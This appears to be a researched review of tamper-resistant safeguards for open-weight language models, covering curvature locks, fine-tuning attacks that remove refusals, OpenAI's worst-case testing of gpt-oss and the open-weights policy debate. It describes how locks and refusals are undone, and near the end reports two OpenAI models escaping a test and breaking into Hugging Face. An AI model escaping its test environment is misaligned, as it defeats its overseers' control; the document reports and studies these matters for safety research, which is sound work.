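Optimization theory links the number of training steps to how sharply the model's error curves. Take a model with a single weight w and an error of ½Lw², which is lowest at w = 0. A larger L makes the curve steeper. The slope at w is Lw, so one training step with step size η gives

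new w = w − ηLw = (1 − ηL) × w

If ηL is between 0 and 2, w gets closer to 0 at every step, but above 2 it overshoots by more each time, so training is stable only when the step size η is below 2/L. With L = 1 and a step size of 0.5, w goes from 8 to 4, 2 and 1. With L = 100 and the same step size, it goes from 8 to −392 to 19,208, so the attacker has to cut the step size below 0.02.

If the model had only one weight, raising its curvature L wouldn't slow the attacker, because the slope grows along with L and a step size of exactly 1/L still reaches the minimum in one step. The delay arises when a second weight has a shallower curve. Suppose the steep weight has L = 100 and the shallow one has L = 1. A step size of 0.01 suits the steep weight but moves the shallow one only 1% closer to its target each step, so it takes 459 steps to shrink that distance a hundredfold. If the defender raises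 the steep weight's L to 10,000 and the attacker reduces the step size to match, it takes about 46,000. The ratio of the steepest curvature to the shallowest is called the condition number.

For a language model, which has billions of weights, the counterpart of L is the largest singular value of the Hessian, the matrix of all second derivatives of the error. A matrix's largest singular value is the largest factor by which it can stretch any input.

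### A lock on all training

In *Locking Open Weight Models with Spectral Deformation*, Rosati, Dionicio and colleagues proposed using this effect to block all further training of a released model. They proved that a defender can control the Hessian's conditioning through the singular values of the weight matrices alone, without computing the Hessian itself, which is too large to compute. They compared the lock to digital rights management, the copy protection on films and e-books, which is backed by laws against breaking it.

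Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, developed the idea and then proved how weak it is against a determined attacker. They considered three ways to slow an attack. The defender could leave the model in a spot that training can't escape, but such spots are rare and hard to find. Or the defender could move the weights far from the ones the attacker wants, but pretrained weights already start close to them. That left raising L. Even for Nesterov's accelerated method, the fastest of its type, the number of steps k that guarantees an error within ε of the minimum is

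k ≥ √(2L × distance² ÷ ε) − 1

where the distance runs from the released weights to the target ones. If L goes up 10,000-fold, k goes up about 100-fold. The formula assumes that the error is bowl-shaped near the starting point.

The defender also has to raise L without changing the model's answers. A model that computes y = a × b × x gives the same answers with a = b = 1 as with a = 100 and b = 0.01. With squared error, the second choice makes the curvature with respect to b 10,000 times as high, so a step size that used to work makes b overshoot by a wide margin. Rosati and colleagues' method, SpecDef, does something similar with a few large matrices, and it changed general-ability scores by at most one point.

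They tested it on an eight-billion-weight Llama 3.1 that had already undergone unlearning with ELM, and compared the defence with ten earlier ones. An attack counted as successful if it raised the WMDP biosecurity score above 60%. The table gives the fewest steps an attack needed to succeed at any learning rate they tried, averaged over three seeds.

| Defence | Fewest steps to pass 60% |
|---|---|
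| None | 10 |
| ELM | 20 |
| RMU | 23 |
| RepNoise | 30 |
| TAR | 66 |
| Strong filter from *Deep Ignorance* (a different model) | 126 |
| SpecDef, high setting | never passed |

The result for the filtered model is hard to reconcile with the 10,000 steps that O'Brien and colleagues reported. The studies aren't directly comparable, since they used a revised version of the test and the model started from a lower score on it. But the gap is large enough that the filtered models need an independent re-test.

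With SpecDef at a high setting, the model's ability to predict text collapsed within about ten steps in every run, which Rosati and colleagues count as a successful defense. Three optimizers designed for steep curvature did not get around it. At a low setting, SpecDef could help the attacker, because steeper curvature also means a bigger update at each step. In one test on harmful requests, the attack took 33 steps on average to pass the threshold or break the model, compared with 293 without SpecDef.

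SpecDef has no trainability at all. It blocks the law firm's contracts as thoroughly as it blocks nerve agents.

### The limit theorem

The main negative result concerns the price of undoing such a lock. Let M be the largest singular value among the weight matrices of a locked network with n layers. For any whole number k, there is a network with the same outputs and at most (k − 1) × n extra layers in which the largest singular value is no more than

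M^(1/k)

The attacker's model grows in proportion to k, while the lock's strength falls to its k-th root. If training works normally once the largest singular value is 10 or less, a lock with M = 100,000 requires k = 5. Squaring M to 10 billion only raises k to 10.

A companion theorem shows that the weight matrices are the only place where a defender can raise the curvature without limit and keep the outputs the same, provided the inputs are bounded and the network's other components don't amplify signals much.

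Rosati and colleagues locked every layer of a model with 360 million weights and measured what it took to undo the lock. As the lock's multiplier rose from 100,000 to 10 million, undoing it required a model about 4, then 6, then 10 times as large. At the strongest setting, each step of the attack took 7.5 seconds instead of 2.7, and the attack needed 9.3 gigabytes of memory instead of 1.6. A gaming graphics card can supply 9.3 gigabytes. If a lock made the $50 attack on the filtered models ten times as expensive, it would still cost only $500.

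The theorem puts an upper limit on how much work an attacker has to do, but a security guarantee would need a lower limit that covers every attack, including those that restructure the model. Nobody has proved one. Rosati and colleagues conclude that slowing training is useful where there is no adversary, such as for preventing people from removing safeguards by accident, but cannot provide security against well-resourced attackers.

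### Flat ground instead of steep

In *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers*, Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026) tried to slow only harmful fine-tuning. They object that the classical formula behind the condition-number argument gives only an upper bound on training time, so training may finish much sooner. They therefore derived a lower bound on how much of the harmful error remains after a given number of steps. This bound depends on both the condition number and the slopes the attacker meets during training. If the harmful error still slopes steeply near the released weights, the attacker makes quick progress whatever the condition number.

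BECON therefore raises the condition number and flattens the harmful error around the released weights. In a test where a fifth of the fine-tuning data was harmful, 23.9% of the undefended model's answers were harmful afterwards. Raising the condition number alone lowered this to 20.1%, flattening alone to 10.4%, and doing both to 3.7%.

Rosati and colleagues had argued against simple flattening, because a flat loss surface lets the attacker take larger steps. Tests on purely harmful data, run on a seven-billion-weight Llama 2, support their argument. The table shows the percentage of harmful answers as the number of passes through the attack data increases.

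| Defence | 5 passes | 20 passes | 50 passes | 100 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAR | 42.6 | 54.5 | 55.1 | 54.9 |
| RepNoise | 13.0 | 15.7 | 43.4 | 55.8 |
| BECON | 1.0 | 27.5 | 50.2 | 52.5 |

BECON also became less protective as the learning rate rose, with harmful answers increasing from 1% to about 55%. Nguyen and colleagues write that it slows harmful fine-tuning "rather than preventing it". The model lost some general ability too, as its score on ARC, a set of school science questions, fell from 76.3% to 71.7%. Their proof assumes a bowl-shaped error surface and training on all the data at every step, but people don't fine-tune language models under those conditions.

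### What applies to every safeguard

The cost ceiling applies to any safeguard in the weights because it depends only on the attacker's alternatives. The limit theorem applies only to defences that rewrite the same model in a form that is harder to train. Rosati and colleagues at one point extend it to any method that works by lengthening harmful training, but their proof doesn't cover all such methods. It doesn't cover data filtering, for example, because a filtered model is missing material that rewriting its weights doesn't supply.

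The theorem also doesn't cover defences that increase the resources each step needs rather than the number of steps. Sakamoto, Ablin and colleagues take this approach in *Locking Pretrained Weights via Deep Low-Rank Residual Distillation*, which raises the memory that training requires. They claim that the lock withstands attackers who know how it works, but TAR's developers were also confident about their own tests.

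*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, also by Rosati's group, shows that a model can contain no information about a task and still learn it in one step. Suppose the task is to output the input x, and the model computes a × x with a = 0. It always outputs zero, which reveals nothing about the task. Its error is ½(a − 1)², so a single gradient step of size 1 takes a from 0 to 1, and the model then performs the task perfectly. Showing that filtering or unlearning has left a model without the knowledge therefore cannot, by itself, guarantee that relearning will be slow.

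The group also ran a short attack on the models from *Deep Ignorance*, training them on WMDP biosecurity questions. The filtered model reached 58.5% on those questions and the unfiltered one 68.9%. When the researchers first rewrote the filtered model's weights without changing its answers, the same training brought it to 69.3%. On questions held back from training, the rewrite raised the filtered model's score after the attack from 45.3% to 54.0%. That was still six points below the unfiltered model, though the spread between runs was nearly as large as that gap. The group calls the reported resistance an artifact of how the weights were written. That claim is too strong for three runs of 293 steps each, and the group also says filtering may still be useful.

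Rosati and colleagues suggest looking for security guarantees in hardware that verifies what software it is running, or in encryption that controls what a user can compute with a model. A developer cannot build either safeguard into the weights alone.

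## Safeguards on released models in practice

Developers decide whether to publish a model, and governments decide whether to let them. These decisions show whether anyone came to rely on durable safeguards. Benchmarks cannot measure that reliance. OpenAI documented one such decision in detail when it released gpt-oss-120b and a smaller model on 5 August 2025.

### How OpenAI tested gpt-oss

Before OpenAI released gpt-oss, developers of open-weight models usually estimated the potential for harm by checking how often the model refused unsafe requests. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) object that this tests only the published version, which a determined attacker will change. They therefore fine-tuned gpt-oss to be as dangerous as possible in biology and cybersecurity, then measured what it could do.

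One of their biology tests requires written answers about the stages of creating a biological threat, and human experts score about 20%. The model that OpenAI released scored zero because it refused to answer, but after the fine-tuning it scored higher than the experts. Someone who saw only the first score would have concluded that the model knew nothing useful.

The imagined attacker had technical skill, good training software, specialised data and at least a million dollars for computing, but could not build a comparable model from scratch. Most of the 2024 papers assumed a much weaker attacker. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), training the larger model took 2.1 million processor-hours, which would cost about $10.5 million at $5 an hour. A million dollars is about a tenth of that, and 20,000 times the $50 estimated for one attack on the filtered models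 in *Deep Ignorance*.

After the team trained gpt-oss-120b not to refuse, it complied with nearly all unsafe requests and kept its general ability. The team then trained one version further on biology and another on computer-security exercises, and evaluated the results.

The first was whether the attacked model reached "High", a danger level in OpenAI's own risk framework. A model reaches High in biology if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The team compared the attacked gpt-oss with o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had placed below High. It beat o3 by one point on one of the internal biology tests and did worse on the rest. In cybersecurity, the extra training raised scores by less than the margin of error, and no model completed any of five simulated network break-ins without hints. The original model had never refused the cybersecurity tasks,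 so there was no safeguard to remove. It failed because it managed its time badly, misused its tools and stopped too early.

OpenAI also considered whether releasing gpt-oss would add much to what people could already download. On most of the biology tests, some other open-weight model, such as DeepSeek's R1 or Kimi K2, already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss. OpenAI had fine-tuned gpt-oss but not the other models, so it probably overestimated how much gpt-oss would add.

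Wallace and colleagues write that these results contributed to the decision to release. The refusal training did not affect the results, because the team had removed it before measuring. A safeguard that survived the attack would have lowered the attacked model's scores, so the method gives a developer credit for a durable safeguard. The method also comes close to the testing by a well-resourced red team that NIST's 2024 draft recommended.

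Three outside parties reviewed the method: the AI evaluator METR, the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, and the researcher Daniel Kang. They made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11, including nine of the 12 that the reviewers had marked most urgent.

The study's weakest point is its comparison with other open models. If ten developers in turn each publish a model that scores three points higher than the last on some test of dangerous ability, each adds little, but the tenth model scores 30 points above the one available at the start. Wallace and colleagues raise this problem and advise developers to consider the absolute level of risk as well.

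### The filter in gpt-oss

OpenAI used one of the protections from the filtering research in gpt-oss. The company removed harmful text, especially about hazardous biology, from the pretraining data and cut several biology datasets by about half.

To test the effect of reducing the biology data in training, Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model that does about as well on general tests but was trained on the full biology datasets. With refusals removed from both, the two models also did about equally well on biology, so the reduction had no visible effect.

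This is consistent with *Deep Ignorance*. A model can still learn a lot of biology from half of a large biology dataset, whereas the strong filter in *Deep Ignorance* dropped every document it flagged. The two OpenAI models also differ in other ways. Still, the result shows that a developer can truthfully report filtering its data without having made the model much less knowledgeable, so the amount removed and the testing afterwards matter more than the statement that the data was filtered.

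Wallace and colleagues suggest that an attacker might gain little by training gpt-oss on more biology data. They also say that training it on the documents filtered out of its original training data could have raised its scores, but they did not try this.

Kawin Ethayarajh of the University of Chicago raised a different concern about filtering in a May 2026 Financial Times story, also published by The Irish Times as *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes*. He said a model that has never seen dangerous material may be too "naive" to detect when someone is using it for harm. Rathi and Radford's medical experiments support this concern for removing whole documents, but not for blanking out individual words.

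### What developers promise

OpenAI warned in the gpt-oss model card that determined attackers could fine-tune the models to bypass refusals or to cause harm directly. In their paper's conclusion, Wallace and colleagues predict that even small open models may reach the High level if progress continues, and that safe releases will then probably need new approaches. Their first example is methods that stop users from tuning a model towards certain tasks, for which they cite TAR and Henderson's work. A year after the TAR paper, OpenAI still listed such methods as needing development.

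Google and Meta gave less detail. For the May 2026 story, reporters removed the refusals from Meta's Llama 3.3 in under ten minutes without specialist hardware. Google called such removal "a known technical challenge facing all open models" and said its own open models go through rigorous safety evaluations before launch. Meta declined to comment, but a person close to the company said it assesses its open models' capabilities before release. Meta withholds versions that it considers a "catastrophic" risk unless it can reduce the danger enough.

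Both responses, as The Irish Times reports them, rely on evaluation before release, and neither includes a claim that the safeguards survive tampering. Under Meta's rule, a durable safeguard could count as a way to reduce the danger, but the story has no example of Meta using one that way.

### Thousands of altered copies

Anyone who removes a model's refusals can upload the result for others. Three counts give an idea of how often people do.

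*Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025), a study of cybercrime, found 11,598 "uncensored" language models among more than 700,000 on Hugging Face. The number of new ones each month rose from 42 in April 2023 to 872 in March 2025. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), by the security company 10a Labs, counted uploads between January 2024 and March 2026 and separated models that someone had altered from compressed copies that other people made of them. A May 2026 NPR story, which WXXI News published as *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, counted only models altered by the most common method.

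| Source | What it counted on Hugging Face | Number |
|---|---|---|
| *Consiglieres in the Shadow* | "Uncensored" models, up to 2025 | 11,598 |
| 10a Labs | Altered originals, January 2024 to March 2026 | 3,471 |
| 10a Labs | Compressed copies of altered models, same period | 8,164 |
| WXXI News | Models altered by the most common method, 2024 | about 600 |
| WXXI News | The same, May 2026 | over 6,000 |

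These numbers measure different things. The NPR figure covers one method but is larger than 10a Labs' count of originals, so it probably includes many copies. The most downloaded entry in *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, Mistral-7B-v0.1, has 20 million downloads but appears to be the developer's own base model, not an altered one. An AI classifier sorted the uploads for 10a Labs and will have made some mistakes.

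10a Labs found about 89 new altered originals a month until late 2025 and about 338 a month afterwards, once a new program had automated the alterations.

Most of these models probably had only ordinary refusal training, which researchers had known since 2023 to be easy to remove. The counts therefore show what happens to the safeguards developers actually ship, but provide no evidence on whether TAR, RepNoise or data filtering would have withstood tampering.

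They also give figures for an attacker's easiest option, which is to use a model that someone else has already altered. Many of the people supplying these models are hobbyists, not the professional team that Tse and colleagues imagined.

Taking the copies down is also difficult, even though three accounts made 52% of them and one of the three has since disappeared from Hugging Face. Each altered original has an average of 2.4 compressed copies, mostly made by other people, in formats that run on home computers. Some copies are hosted on other sites. 10a Labs points out that deleting one upload removes only one copy of a model that exists in many places.

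Because the models run on private machines, much less is known about how people use them. 10a Labs found 1,643 publicly posted programs that use or recommend an altered model. It classed a quarter of them as explicitly malicious, such as those built for fraud or writing malware, and the rest as ambiguous. WXXI News reports a claim in a pro-ISIS chat room that someone had used such a model to research explosives. It also reports legitimate uses, such as law enforcement agencies simulating terrorist attacks. These cases show that people use the models for both malicious and legitimate purposes, but not how often, or whether criminals got anything they couldn't have found with a search engine.

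### The dispute over open release

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which the British government commissioned, recommends safeguards outside the model as well as within it. As WXXI News summarises it, hosting sites can restrict models trained specifically for harmful purposes, and developers should evaluate the potential for harm before release. The report acknowledges that these measures have a drawback, since the features that make a model useful in medicine or research can also help an attacker, and after release "distinguishing legitimate from malicious uses can be difficult".

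The argument intensified in July 2026, after reports that some US officials were considering a ban on American companies using Chinese open-weight models. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, wrote an open letter urging policymakers not to impose broad "premature restrictions" on open weights. According to The Indian Express' *Why Anthropic backs open-weight AI models*, more than two dozen companies had signed it by the end of July, including Meta, Microsoft, Google and OpenAI. The signatories argued that open weights widen access to AI, strengthen competition and give customers more control, that openness makes safeguards easier to develop, and that broad access helps defenders more than attackers.

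An incident that month gave them a good example. Hugging Face was investigating a break-in, which OpenAI later traced to two of its own models that had escaped from a test. Straight Arrow's *Nvidia creates AI security alliance after OpenAI hack. But OpenAI isn't invited* reports that the leading American models' guardrails blocked the analysis, so Hugging Face used GLM 5.2, a Chinese open-weight model that it could run itself. Nvidia and 36 other companies then formed an alliance to share open models and tools for defence. The case also counts against making refusals permanent, because a defender could not then correct a model that wrongly refused.

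Anthropic did not sign the letter. In *Our position on open-weights models*, its chief executive, Amodei (2026), wrote that the company had never called for a ban and that open models without dangerous capabilities are a public good. He agreed with the letter about access, competition and control, but disagreed that openness makes safeguards easier or favours defenders. His example was biology, where a capable model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while building defences would take years. He would rather limit chip exports, stop the large-scale copying of models through distillation, and require safety tests of all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

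Both sides have a commercial interest. Anthropic sells access to closed models, and some of its critics accused it of wanting a ban to protect that business. Nvidia sells the chips that open models run on. Their factual disagreement is narrower than the public quarrel suggests, and is mainly about how quickly defenders can use a new ability compared with attackers. The answer is probably different for software, which a company can patch within days, than for disease.

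The blogger thezvi goes further than Amodei. He headed a section of his July newsletter, *AI #179 Part 2*, "Open Weights Frontier Models Are Unsafe And Nothing Can Fix This", and argues that no law can both prevent catastrophes and let anyone publish any open model they like. He was discussing the FRONTIER Act, which he had not yet read in full. The bipartisan bill in Congress would require safety plans and incident reports and create an emergency power to shut models down. He also complained that opponents treat even a law that places no limits on open models as an attack on them.

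*An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, from the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, instead proposes protecting leading companies from antitrust law so that they could cooperate on security. In return, they would publish capable open models on a regular schedule, each after passing an independent risk evaluation. A durable safeguard could help a model pass, but only if the evaluators tried to remove it, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss.

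One proposal comes close to what forecasters hoped for in 2024. Amodei wrote that the risk of open models "should emerge from testing, rather than be decided in advance". He named research by the company AE Studio with Anthropic as a promising way to make such models safer. The method changes pretraining so that the model stores chosen kinds of dangerous knowledge, such as advanced virology, in separate modules, which the developer deletes before publishing the weights. One training run could then produce a full model for trusted users and a reduced one for everyone else, which would remove much of the cost of Rathi and Radford's similar plan.

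According to a press release from AE Studio (2026), a single model trained this way matched several models trained separately at every size tested, and the reduced version resisted simulated attackers' attempts to train the knowledge back in. The developers ran these attacks themselves, and TAR also withstood most of its own developers' attacks. Amodei called the method promising but did not say that Anthropic would publish a model because of it.
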